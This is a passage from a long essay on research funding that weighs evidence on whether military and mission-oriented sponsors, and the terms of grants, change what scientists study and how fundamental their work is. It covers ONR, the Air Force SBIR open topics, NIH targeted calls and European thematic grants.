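Still, few physicists are as productive as Scully. His papers show that the two kinds of work are compatible, but not how an average physicist on a laser contract divided their time. Even Scully might have spent more time on foundations if someone had paid him to.

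### What the successes leave out

Particle physics and nonlinear optics are easy to cite because they were funded, while unfunded subjects leave fewer discoveries to compare with them. Oreskes makes this complaint about oceanography. NHBS's description of her book, *Science on a Mission*, says Navy money produced important areas of knowledge but also "domains of ignorance".

Her evidence is mixed. According to BSPS's *Science on a Mission*, a review of the book, deep-sea research had to fit Navy priorities such as salvaging objects lost at sea. Some scientists at one oceanographic institution thought the money was pulling it towards applied work at the expense of basic science. Yet research for these practical purposes helped lead to the discovery of hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the ocean floor. The discovery supports Kevles's view that a sponsor with practical aims can end up paying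 for fundamental science.

Defenders can answer the complaint about ignorance by arguing that every sponsor leaves most subjects unstudied. A civilian agency with a panel of eminent physicists would also have favourites, as the dispute over the Stanford machine suggests. Rabi fought large accelerators, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg worried about their effect on low-energy physics.

Defenders can also point to the size of the budget. When Bell objected that particle physics was taking too much money, Seaborg, by then head of the AEC, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, proposed building the accelerator and giving other fields more money too. Their answer was plausible at the time, since federal funding for basic research at universities rose from $127 million in 1958 to $564 million in 1964, according to Wang. The argument is less convincing for the years before Sputnik. Killian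 said in 1959 that since the Korean War, funding for the development of "things" had grown proportionally faster than funding for basic research, and that this had begun to change only in the previous year and a half.

### A generous period

The answer also depends on the growth continuing. According to a history published by Optica, formerly the Optical Society of America, Pentagon auditors had found by the mid-1960s that military spending on basic research gave a disappointing return. Budget officials doubted that the country could keep increasing this spending while it fought in Vietnam. In 1980 George Gamota, a Pentagon research director quoted in Science for the People, described the department's relationship with universities as strong through the early 1960s and weaker afterwards. He was trying to repair that relationship, so he had some reason to describe the earlier years favorably,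 but his dates are consistent with the auditors' findings. Cuts in military research followed in the 1970s.

The auditors' finding suggests that the armed forces had not permanently accepted the case for open-ended research. ONR's arrangement worked as long as officials counted trained people and scientific leadership as benefits. Someone looking for a weapon or a patent from a particular grant could easily conclude that the money had been wasted.

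Killian answered that ONR's influence outlasted its few good years. Its contracting procedures prepared the way for the National Science Foundation, and the AEC and the rest of the Defense Department generally adopted them. The principle of leaving university scientists alone could therefore survive a cut in any one sponsor's budget, although this did little to help scientists whose own grants had ended. Kevles's position is simpler to defend because his article covers the years from 1945 to the mid-1950s, and he can be right about them even if military sponsors later became less patient.

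The history of particle physics after the 1960s can even support his view. In the early 1980s, according to The Wilson Quarterly, American physicists urged the Reagan administration to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring-shaped accelerator about 52 miles around. Supporters said it was essential to further progress and would keep the United States ahead of its international competitors. Similar arguments had helped Stanford get its machine, but prestige was no longer a good enough reason to pay for one. The government eventually rejected the collider, which would have been the field's largest machine. By then, in Wang's account, the country cared more about economic competitiveness than intellectual achievement.

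## The view that the terms of an award matter more than who pays

Stanford's physicists preferred the Office of Naval Research to the Atomic Energy Commission as a sponsor because it left universities more freedom. Both agencies funded physics largely for reasons of national security, so the preference had more to do with the conditions on the money than with its purpose. Economists who study innovation have generalized this view. If they are right, a Navy grant with few conditions should affect a scientist's work much as a civilian grant on the same terms would. A medical charity that demands a specific result by a set date could push her towards applied research just as an army could.

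### How the terms act on research

A sponsor has the most direct control over research when it chooses the topic. A scientist who wants to study something else has to adapt her question to the call, apply elsewhere or abandon the question. An open call lets applicants choose their topics, but the sponsor can still pick the projects that suit it, as the Defense Department did at Stanford.

The length of an award limits how long a scientist can go without results. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, studied the 150 American universities and colleges with the most research funding, where the median grant was $300,000 over three years. A scientist who must apply for her next grant during the third year has good reason to avoid a problem that might take five years.

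Milestones and deliverables tie payment to results that the sponsor named in advance. They protect the sponsor from paying for work that nobody does, but they also make it harder for researchers to follow up unexpected findings. A chemist who notices something odd in the fourth month may have to ignore it if she owes the sponsor a working sample in the sixth, even if the sponsor would have liked to know the explanation.

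Some sponsors employ programme managers who can redirect a project or stop it early, as is typical of ARPA and the agencies modelled on it. Researchers need to show these managers that they are making progress, which is easier with a prototype than with an unfinished theory. But a manager who knows the science well may also protect a difficult project that a committee would have cut. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, credit the ARPA model with enabling breakthroughs but warn that it is hard to copy because few people have the talent to run such programmes.

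Limits on publication may influence which projects a scientist accepts, even if they don't change her daily work. Papers bring her recognition and help her get her next job, so a project she cannot publish has to offer something else, such as higher pay. Secrecy also prevents people outside the project from building on its results, so an award can pay for good basic research that contributes very little to the field.

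Equipment usually outlasts the award that paid for it and can keep drawing scientists to the same subject, as microwave equipment did after the war. How much this narrows research depends on the machine. Physicists could use the Stanford accelerator for many different experiments, whereas a test rig for one type of engine is of little use for anything else.

The terms of an award may affect students longer than anyone else. An American doctorate usually takes more than three years, so a student may start under one grant and finish under another, and her supervisor has to find a thesis topic that suits both. A student funded by a research contract may spend most of her time on the deliverable and become expert in the methods it requires. She may well keep using those methods in her own laboratory, even with a different sponsor.

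Most awards combine several of these conditions. A contract for a specified product often has milestones too, and longer grants tend to be larger, so it is hard to tell which condition changed the research.

### Why a practical sponsor might leave scientists free

Economists have traditionally argued that governments should pay for basic research because firms cannot capture enough of its value. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, give a different reason. They remove the traditional problem by assuming that a firm can buy exclusive rights to an idea at any stage of its development, and then ask who should control the research. In their model, a university promises scientists that they can choose their own approach. A firm cannot make this promise because, once the work has begun, its owner will always prefer the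 most profitable approach. The owner can enforce that choice by, for example, buying laboratory equipment that suits only one kind of experiment.

A product in the model takes several stages of research, and it earns nothing unless every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical line, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative that she may find more interesting but that does nothing for the product. A free scientist prefers the practical line with probability *α*. A directed scientist always follows it, but demands higher pay because she may have to do work she dislikes. If success at a stage is worth *V*, the sponsor can expect:

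directed research = *pV* − directed pay

free research = *αpV* − free pay

Directing research is worthwhile when the increase in the chance of success is worth more than the extra pay it requires. The sponsor calculates the value of success at an early stage by working backwards from the final product, because completing one stage is worth only what the next stage can be expected to earn.

In an example with invented numbers, a product worth 100 needs three stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success if scientists follow the practical line. Free scientists cost 1 per stage and have a 0.6 chance of following that line, while directed scientists cost 10 per stage and always follow it.

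| Stage | Value of success | Directed | Free | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = **40** | 0.3 × 100 − 1 = **29** | Direction |
| Middle | 40 | 0.5 × 40 − 10 = **10** | 0.3 × 40 − 1 = **11** | Freedom |
| First | 11 | 0.5 × 11 − 10 = **−4.5** | 0.3 × 11 − 1 = **2.3** | Freedom |

Close to the finished product, success is worth enough to justify paying to direct the scientists' work. At the first stage, the likely reward is smaller than the cost of directing them. A sponsor that insisted on directing all three stages would expect to lose 5 and would have no reason to start, although the product would have a 12.5% chance of success, compared with 4.5% under the cheaper arrangement. In this example, early work is better left free because freedom costs less, even though free scientists are less likely to succeed at every stage.

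### What the model assumes

The illustration's result depends mostly on its assumption that directed scientists cost ten times as much as free ones. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Scott Stern, who compared the job offers that individual new biology PhDs received and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. If directed scientists cost only 1.25 times as much as free ones, direction is better at all three stages.

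A longer project would not restore the result. Under the article's condition, free research can be worth funding at a stage too early for directed research only if the pay gap, as a fraction of free pay, exceeds (1 − *α*)/*α*. If free scientists follow the practical line 60% of the time (*α* = 0.6), the gap has to exceed 67%. With a gap of 25%, they would have to follow it more than 80% of the time.

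Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's figures understate the gap. He could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and some scientists might not join a firm at any salary. The basic model also leaves out supervisors' wages. Both points are reasonable, but neither gives a number that a sponsor could use.

The model also assumes that whoever directs the research knows which line is practical. That is plausible for the last tests of a drug, but much less so for the first experiments on an unexplained disease. If managers in the illustration picked the right line only 60% of the time, they would do no better than free scientists and still cost more. In an extension of the model, a manager needs effort to learn which line is better, and more effort is worthwhile as the product gets closer. Firms should therefore control late research more tightly than early research. Aghion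 and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests.

In the basic model, work off the practical line has no value, an assumption many scientists would dispute. In another extension, such work can start entirely new lines of research, which gives freedom a benefit besides lower pay. In the illustration, freedom would be better even at the last stage if this other work were worth more than 27.5 on average. Firms in the model never pursue the new lines, because these are too many stages from a product to cover a firm's wages. As evidence that firms stay on narrow lines, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its core business. As they acknowledge, this isn't a sharp test. A company can change its research a good deal without changing its business.

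In the model, research is "basic" if it is many stages away from a product, whereas the OECD's definition depends on whether the researcher has an application in view. A scientist who takes the first step towards a planned drug is doing basic research in the model but may be doing applied research by the OECD's definition. The model is therefore better at explaining why a sponsor with a practical aim might give scientists freedom than at predicting how fundamental their work will be.

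### Open and specified topics at the US Air Force

A good test of the view would have the same sponsor offer two sets of terms at once. The US Air Force came close in 2018, when it changed its part of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which funds research and development at small firms. The Air Force had always specified what it wanted, such as a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. It now also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types of competition. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force.

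They used a regression discontinuity design, which relies on a cut-off between winners and losers. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded the highest scores until the money for that competition ran out. A firm just above the line should closely resemble one just below it, so a jump in later results at the line is probably an effect of the award. Howell and colleagues gave firms near the line more weight and adjusted for the general relationship between a firm's rank and its later success. In simplified form, they estimated:

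later outcome = *b*₁ × award + *b*₂ × (award × open topic) + adjustments for rank, score and competition

Here *b*₁ is the effect of winning an award with a specified topic, and *b*₁ + *b*₂ is the effect of winning an open one. For later defence contracts outside the small-business programme, the estimates of *b*₁ and *b*₂ were −8.6 and +20.0 percentage points, so winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting such a contract by 11.4 points. The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before.

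| Later outcome | Effect of winning with an open topic | Effect of winning with a specified topic |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | −8.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No significant effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weakly significant |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | No significant effect |
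| More than one further SBIR award | No effect | Positive, weakly significant |

The margins of error are wide, but the open awards clearly did better on the outcomes the Air Force wanted. They were also smaller and shorter, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine, so extra money and time cannot explain the difference.

Selection might explain these results, because the open competitions attracted different firms. Before applying, 9.7% of open applicants had received venture capital, compared with 2.3% of other applicants. Howell and colleagues found that adjusting for age, size and technology made little difference, and that younger or smaller firms did not account for the results. They also examined 507 firms that had applied for specified topics before applying for an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of an outside defence contract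 by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7 points. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant after adjustments, so that result may depend more on which firms applied.

Some specified topics were also broader than others. Howell and colleagues used software to compare the text of the proposals for each topic, and counted a topic as less specific if its proposals varied a lot. Winning an award on one of these topics had a better effect on patents than winning one on a narrow topic. The broader and narrower topics attracted very similar firms, which supports the idea that the breadth of the call itself mattered.

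None of these outcomes measures how fundamental the research was. A patent's originality score measures how widely the earlier patents it cites are spread across technical classes. It is one minus the sum of the squared shares of citations in each class, so a patent that cites only one class scores 0 and one that divides its citations equally between two scores 0.5. An inventor can combine ideas from several fields without explaining anything about any of them. The programme also funds only applied research and development at small firms, which care more about customers and investors than about academic journals.

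Howell and colleagues think open topics worked partly because firms could offer technology the Air Force had not known to ask for, which they were often already developing for civilian customers. If so, the award did little to change the firms' direction, much as Kevles believed physicists kept control of their programme. The award also did not make the firms' work less military. The defence company Anduril got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023.

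In 2022, Congress ordered every part of the Defense Department with a small-business programme to run open competitions. In a Cato Institute brief that year on an earlier draft of their paper, however, Howell and colleagues wrote that they could not be sure switching entirely to open topics would be best, because specified topics might have benefits they had not observed.

### Patience and freedom in medical research

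*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known comparison for academic science, examines life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, had appointed as investigators. The institute tolerated early failure and gave them great freedom to experiment. The comparison group held grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, which reviewed its grantees more often, set deliverables in advance and was less forgiving of failure when they applied for renewal.

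Since Howard Hughes investigators are already very successful when the institute appoints them, a simple comparison with NIH grantees would mostly measure how well the institute chooses. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records made them likely candidates for an appointment, and compared how each group's work changed over time. The Howard Hughes investigators went on to publish high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH grantees, and were more likely to move into new lines of research. According to Myers and Tham's account of the study, the investigators also produced more low-impact papers, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

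This work is closer to basic research than anything in the Air Force study, and both sponsors have a mission in health. But the awards came from different payers and also differed in size, length and freedom, so the study cannot show which of these differences mattered. The institute may also have recognized people who were about to try something new, and weighting by past records doesn't rule this out.

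Myers and Tham tried to separate the effects of a grant's size and length by surveying American professors. They asked how an unexpected grant, with a randomly chosen size and length, would change the professors' research. The options included taking more risks, working faster and moving to less related projects. Changing the size or length of the grant by 15–30% changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to explore. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design mostly affects who applies and has little effect on what the winners do.

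The survey's result makes it less likely that money alone led the Howard Hughes investigators to new subjects. It is weaker evidence against the importance of terms in general. The professors only said what they would do with an imaginary grant. Because that grant let them work on any project they liked, the survey can't show what happens when a sponsor chooses the topic or demands a deliverable. The changes in the grant were also small compared with the difference between the NIH's conditions and those of Howard Hughes.

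### When a sponsor can specify the work

Loose terms are not always better. Clancy and colleagues suggest that a policymaker ask whether she can describe the problem, say what would count as a solution, and identify the people most able to find it. If she can describe only the problem, she can pay for work in that area and leave the outcome open. If she can also say what would count as a solution, she can pay researchers when they succeed, which gives them a stronger incentive and makes them bear more of the risk of failure. If she can do neither, she can still choose capable people and let them decide what to work on.

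After withdrawing an earlier contract, NASA held an open competition for companies to carry supplies to the International Space Station. It paid them fixed amounts as they reached agreed milestones. The programme helped SpaceX and other new companies develop the capabilities they needed. Milestones suited this work because NASA could define a solution and engineers could agree in advance on what counted as a successful step.

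Biofuels show how the same terms can suit one project and fail another. A 2007 law required American fuel suppliers to blend in rising amounts of biofuel, which guaranteed a market for producers who could make it. Producers of corn ethanol already had a mature process and met their targets through 2022. Making ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still required scientific and engineering advances, which a guaranteed market did not provide. Production fell so far short that the government repeatedly lowered the target.

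A vague target like "improve pandemic preparedness" may be clear enough for a grant, but a sponsor that paid only on success could always claim that the researchers had not met it. Researchers who expected such a dispute would put in less effort. Clancy and colleagues suggest that this sponsor would need a target like a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. Nobody can write a target that precise for most basic research, because it would have to describe what the research is meant to discover. *Scientific Grant Funding*, an overview chapter on grants as a policy tool, also favours grants over prizes and procurement contracts for early, exploratory science.

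Delegation is also risky, because scientists may choose subjects that do little for the sponsor's goal. Clancy and colleagues base their advice on economic theory and selected cases, so it is more useful for choosing an award than for estimating how much the award will change research.

### Who sets the terms

The same advice suggests why an award's terms are hard to separate from the sponsor's mission. An army that wants a lighter battery can specify its weight and the charge it must hold, but an institute that wants to understand ageing can't describe the answer in advance. If research under contracts with deliverables is more applied, part of the reason may be that sponsors who want applied results prefer such contracts. The Air Force study avoids this problem because one sponsor offered both kinds of topic, but it includes no comparable experiment for university scientists.

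Sponsors can also lose patience, as the Pentagon did with basic research in the 1960s. In Aghion and colleagues' model, scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom only because they can rely on keeping it. Universities can promise this freedom more credibly than firms, partly because their administrators gain little from directing research. Tenure, which gives a professor a permanent post, strengthens the promise. A military agency can let a professor work freely under one contract and require deliverables in the next.

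Myers and Tham's survey suggests that job security affects how scientists use a generous award. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Those without tenure may have reasoned that a long grant would not protect them if a project failed and their university did not keep them.

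## Do scientists change topic when money is offered?

Myers and Tham asked professors about an imaginary grant that let them choose the subject. The NIH also offers real grants for subjects it chooses. Each targeted call typically offers $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers had earlier used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a different subject. He concluded that even a small change takes a substantial amount.

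### What it costs to move a biomedical scientist

Myers checked whether winning a targeted grant changes what a scientist publishes. NIH reviewers judge a proposal alongside others in the same branch of science, but it then competes for money within one institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. One of two equally good proposals can therefore lose because its institute has a tighter budget. Myers compared such winners and losers and found that the winners published more and that their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

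He then inferred the price of a change of subject from scientists' decisions about whether to apply, using 453 calls from 2006 to 2009. In simplified form, his model treats the decision as a trade-off:

benefit of applying = expected value of the money − cost of adapting to the topic

The expected value depends partly on how many others are likely to compete. Nobody can directly observe how hard it is for scientists to adapt to a new topic, but their choices give an indication. If they are equally willing to apply for $1 million to work on a familiar topic and for $4 million to work on a more distant one, the extra distance offsets a fourfold increase in funds.

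Myers measured distance with an algorithm that compares the subjects of two documents, *a* and *b*:

similarity = Σ (weight of topic *j* in *a* × weight of topic *j* in *b*)

A topic has more weight if it appears often in the document and rarely elsewhere. The weight is proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the topic's overall frequency. If one topic has a frequency of 1 in 100 and another of 1 in 10,000, a match on the rarer topic adds 100 times as much to the score, other things being equal. Two papers on the Zika virus therefore get a much higher similarity score than two papers that share only the general topic of viruses.

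On this basis, Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million before changing her research by 30%. That is more than the NIH usually sets aside for a whole targeted call. A 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a one-standard-deviation change at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract includes neither figure, but the article's online appendix repeats the fourfold increase.

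One standard deviation is not a large change, and an outsider would see little difference between projects that far apart. In the appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average next project, about one standard deviation further away, would be to test a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys.

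Changing topic can require new equipment, and a single piece of laboratory apparatus often costs more than $100,000. A scientist also gives up some of the advantage of knowing her subject. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, examined nearly a million biomedical publications and found that papers by teams with more experience of the topic were more likely to be among the most cited. This is only a correlation, and the studies Alnor reviews have mixed results on whether scientists who switch topics lose citations. Still, a scientist who expects to lose citations has a reason to keep her topic, even if a grant is available for a new one.

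Whether scientists apply for a funding call depends more on how close it is to their previous work than on how much money it offers, according to the American Economic Association's summary of Myers's results. A targeted call therefore attracts mostly scientists who already work near the topic. Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for it.

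The $4 million estimate may not apply to every topic. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fund areas in which the agency has no active grants. If scientists have avoided these areas because they find them unappealing, getting them to switch could cost more than it would for a popular subject. Congress also influences the calls, and it tends to request research on diseases with well-organized advocates and good scientific prospects, which would lower the estimate. The estimate is also for biomedical scientists, who need laboratories, so theorists might switch for less.

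### Thematic grants in Britain, Norway and Switzerland

Myers compared winners and losers among scientists who had applied for NIH money, while researchers in Europe have compared scientists who won different kinds of grant. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Some held thematic grants, for which the funder had proposed the aims, and others held responsive grants, for which the scientists had proposed their own. Madsen and Nielsen used citation links to sort the scientists' papers into topics, then compared each person's mix of topics before, during and after the grant.

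The scientists with thematic grants changed their mix of topics slightly more than those with responsive grants, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the money ran out. Thematic funding did not make their research more varied, though it might have if they had permanently added the funder's subject to their own.

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) compared targeted and untargeted awards from the Norwegian and Swiss research councils. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that scientists with targeted awards changed topic more, or more abruptly, than those with untargeted awards. Changes were gradual and similar in size under both kinds of funding.

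*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a 2025 conference abstract by Brady, Traag and colleagues, describes data on more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes and more than 80,000 from 70 untargeted ones. Those data still included a Danish foundation, so the numbers behind the Norwegian and Swiss results are probably smaller. The team sorted the lead researchers' papers into topics (more than 4,000, according to RoRI's *Research funding landscape analysis*) and calculated how likely each researcher was to publish on a topic before and after the award. Since all fields change over time, they used the changes among scientists with untargeted awards as a baseline.

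Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape* reported the conclusion that targeted calls do not change what scientists study in the longer term. RoRI's own claim is weaker. It says its findings do not suggest that targeted funding is ineffective, because the effects depend on the programme and may not show up in publications. For example, a programme meant to bring scientists together with water companies might lead to contracts and advice that a database of papers misses.

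Both European studies also measure how far scientists moved, which is different from whether they moved where the funder wanted. A chemist who uses an untargeted grant to follow an unexpected result may end up as far from her old work as a colleague who answers a call on climate change. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that changes of direction between award and publication were common. Many of those who changed could do so because their funding gave them some protected space. One interviewee compared some funders to trains, which can only reach a set destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. If untargeted grants give scientists more freedom to explore, equal movement under both kinds of award doesn't show that targeted calls have no influence.

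### American energy research and Swedish calls

Two 2026 studies also examined the direction of the change by comparing scientists' papers with the topic the funder had advertised or paid for. Their findings seem to conflict on whether the money matters.

Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, studied scientists with grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. They compared these scientists' publications with those of matched controls, who had similar characteristics but no such grants. After the award, the funded scientists' research moved closer to the grant's topic than the controls' did. The difference was largest for grants from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) and smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls.

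*ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) describes ARPA-E as a branch of the Energy Department that funds risky projects in the hope of large technological gains. The agency copies the Pentagon's ARPA, now called DARPA, and explicitly tries to bring new scientists into clean energy. It has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. That averages about $2.5 million per project, roughly what the NIH sets aside for an entire targeted call. If Myers is right about the cost of changing subject, ARPA-E should move scientists further from their current topics than most funders do.

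Swedish evidence suggests the opposite. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) studies targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. An earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), describes 21 calls between 2011 and 2018. The foundation supplied the names of all applicants, including those it rejected, and Mancuso and Broström added comparable scientists in the same fields who had not applied. They then used software to measure how closely each person's publications matched the text of the call, both before and after it was issued.

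Scientists who applied for the funding shifted their research towards the call's topic more than those who did not apply. But the study found no significant difference in how fast winners and unsuccessful applicants shifted. The number of papers each group later published did not explain this. In the 2023 version, the absence of an additional shift among winners was particularly striking for men and junior researchers.

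### Why both results could be right

The two studies may simply have used different comparison groups. In the invented example below, a score of 100 means a scientist's papers match the call's topic perfectly.

| | Before the call | After the call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and won | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Applied and lost | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Did not apply | 40 | 44 | +4 |

Comparing winners with non-applicants suggests that the grant moved winners by eight points, but the effect disappears when the comparison is with unsuccessful applicants. If most of Popp and colleagues' matched controls had never applied, their result is close to Mancuso and Broström's finding that applicants move more than non-applicants, and the two studies need not conflict.

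Comparison groups cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Myers also compared winners with losers and found that the winners moved closer to the call. His comparison relied on differences in NIH budgets that were unrelated to the proposals. The Swedish foundation chose its winners, and it may have favoured people with a strong record in the subject, who had less room to move closer to it. If the losers started further away, they could have moved as far without the grant as the winners did with it, which would hide a real effect of the money.

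The difference between ARPA-E and the general calls may also reflect how close scientists' earlier work was to the funded topic. A chemist who answers a general call proposes her own topic, so her earlier papers probably resemble it already. ARPA-E recruits people from outside clean energy, so their topics can change more.

Rejected applicants still moved more than people who had not applied, and Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing the proposal may be the reason. An applicant has to read about the subject, think of a project and often find new collaborators. She may then look for money elsewhere or carry out a cheaper version of the project. An earlier study of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research, which Mancuso and Broström summarize, also found a difference between rejected applicants and people who had not applied, though in the number of papers they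 published rather than the topic. Applicants went on to publish more than comparable scientists who had not applied, whether or not they won funding.

Other funders may have wanted the same research. Mancuso and Broström note that industry's preferences often help determine the subjects of targeted calls, and several funders can follow the preferences of the same companies. A scientist who loses one competition for work on new materials may then win another. She still counts as unfunded in the Swedish comparison even though she has been paid to work on the topic, so the difference between winners and losers shrinks. Records of the losers' later grants would show how often this happened.

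Applicants may already have been moving to the topic before the funder offered money for it. A scientist who became interested in a topic last year is likely to apply when a call for it appears, and would probably have published on it anyway. Matching her with a non-applicant who had a similar publication record doesn't solve the problem, because papers take time to appear. Their records can look identical even if she has already bought the equipment for her next project.

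These explanations have very different consequences for a funder. Suppose a foundation receives ten proposals for each grant. If writing a proposal changes people's research, the foundation influences ten scientists for every one it pays, and a call may be a cheap way to build up a subject. If all ten were already moving to the topic, it has changed nobody's choice, though its money may still help the winner do better work. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated the treatment effect from the selection effect. A funder could separate them by inviting a random group of scientists to apply and choosing winners by lottery from a pool of good proposals.

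The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell how much other research a call displaces. The Sloan Foundation, which funded the work by Popp and colleagues, asked who does the research when an agency announces a new priority. Established scientists who switch to the new subject may speed up progress on it, but they leave their old subjects. If newcomers do the work, the older subjects need not lose anyone. If the applicants were already changing subject, their old subjects would have lost them even without the call.

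### Relabelling

A scientist can also adapt to a call by describing the same research differently. Someone who studies how proteins fold can truthfully present her work as cancer research to one funder and dementia research to another. Sponsors can do this too, as the Army did when it linked William Spicer's semiconductor research to night vision. Comparing the Army's descriptions with its priorities would have shown an excellent match, but that match wouldn't have been evidence that Spicer had changed his research.

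The Norwegian and Swiss results are consistent with some scientists relabelling their work. RoRI found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive topic than the same scientists' other work, while their publications overall changed little. The scientists may have done one real project for the funder alongside their usual research. But they choose which papers to credit to each grant, so they may also have picked the ones that best fitted the call.

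Political pressure in the United States has provided a test of how much scientists change their wording and their research questions. In early 2025, the press reported that federal agencies were screening grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 economics working papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists often circulate working papers before journals review them, so changes show up quickly. The study compared American papers whose authors mostly worked at universities that depended more than average on federal research money with papers from less dependent universities.

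After the list appeared, the probability that a paper used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the dependent universities. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of the whole team's. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment. The rest came from papers on other questions, where economists presumably dropped a passing reference or chose another word.

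Even this does not fully separate the two kinds of change, because the count still depends on the flagged words. An economist who kept studying the pay gap but avoided every word on the list would look the same as one who had dropped the subject. The list also covers some subjects better than others. Before 2025, 85% of papers on gender or race used a flagged word in that context, but only 25% of papers on the environment did, so a search for those words could miss a large change in environmental economics.

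These economists were avoiding a subject under pressure, which is different from taking one up for money. Still, the decline also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, so the government seems to have influenced people whose projects it was not paying for. The rejected Swedish applicants may have responded similarly to a funder's priorities.

Some measures are harder for authors to manipulate than others. Authors can easily borrow words from a funding call for their abstracts, and with a formula like the one Myers used, a single rare term can raise the score considerably. Madsen and Nielsen's method relies on citations, which an author can't change just by rephrasing a sentence. The US National Library of Medicine assigns standard subject headings to biomedical papers, so authors don't choose these labels, but the headings can be wrong. When Myers ran the abstract of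 *The Elasticity of Science* through the library's software, it mistakenly picked out "elasticity", a heading that refers to the way materials spring back into shape.

Interviews can uncover reasons that none of these measures record. Several of Coburn's interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had redeployed them to work on COVID. In a database, this would look like a large change of topic around 2020, and an analyst might well attribute it to a grant the researchers held at the time. But people who have relabelled their work may not want to admit it, and 21 interviews cannot show how common redeployment or relabelling is. Gläser and Laudel reviewed the research on how funding and other forms of governance affect the content of science, and concluded that little is known so far about these effects.

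### New topics and applied topics

Even if all the movement between topics in these studies is real, it is weak evidence about the balance between basic and applied research. Myers's hypothetical virologist would be testing a vaccine in monkeys whether she chose dengue or the monkey equivalent of HIV. His example of a more distant project, a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses, could be the most useful of the three for understanding how viruses evolve.

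A targeted call can even favour basic research. One of the NIH calls in Myers's data asked for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. Biologists can use such tools to find out what the microbes do. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used targeted calls partly to support high-risk science that might do badly in ordinary peer review.

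A project's topic reveals little about whether the research is basic or applied. ARPA-E, an agency in the US Energy Department, funds work across the range from basic to applied. According to ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, ARPA-E projects produced an average of 2.42 publications and 0.52 patents each, and were five times as likely as similar awards from other parts of the department to produce both a publication and a patent. A grantee might publish one paper on how to make a battery last longer and another on why batteries fail. A program that compared the papers' vocabulary with a call for battery research could give both the same score.

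## Does directed money make research less fundamental?

A study of research topics would miss the change that Forman and the Bowman committee worried about, because a researcher can stop asking why batteries fail and still work on batteries. Goldfarb (2001), in *The Effect of Government Contracting On Academic Research*, instead used scientists' publications and citations to look for the effects of a sponsor with practical goals. He studied 221 university researchers whom NASA's aerospace engineering programme was funding in 1981. By 1988, 79% of them, or about 175 people, had left the programme.

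### Why researchers left NASA's programme

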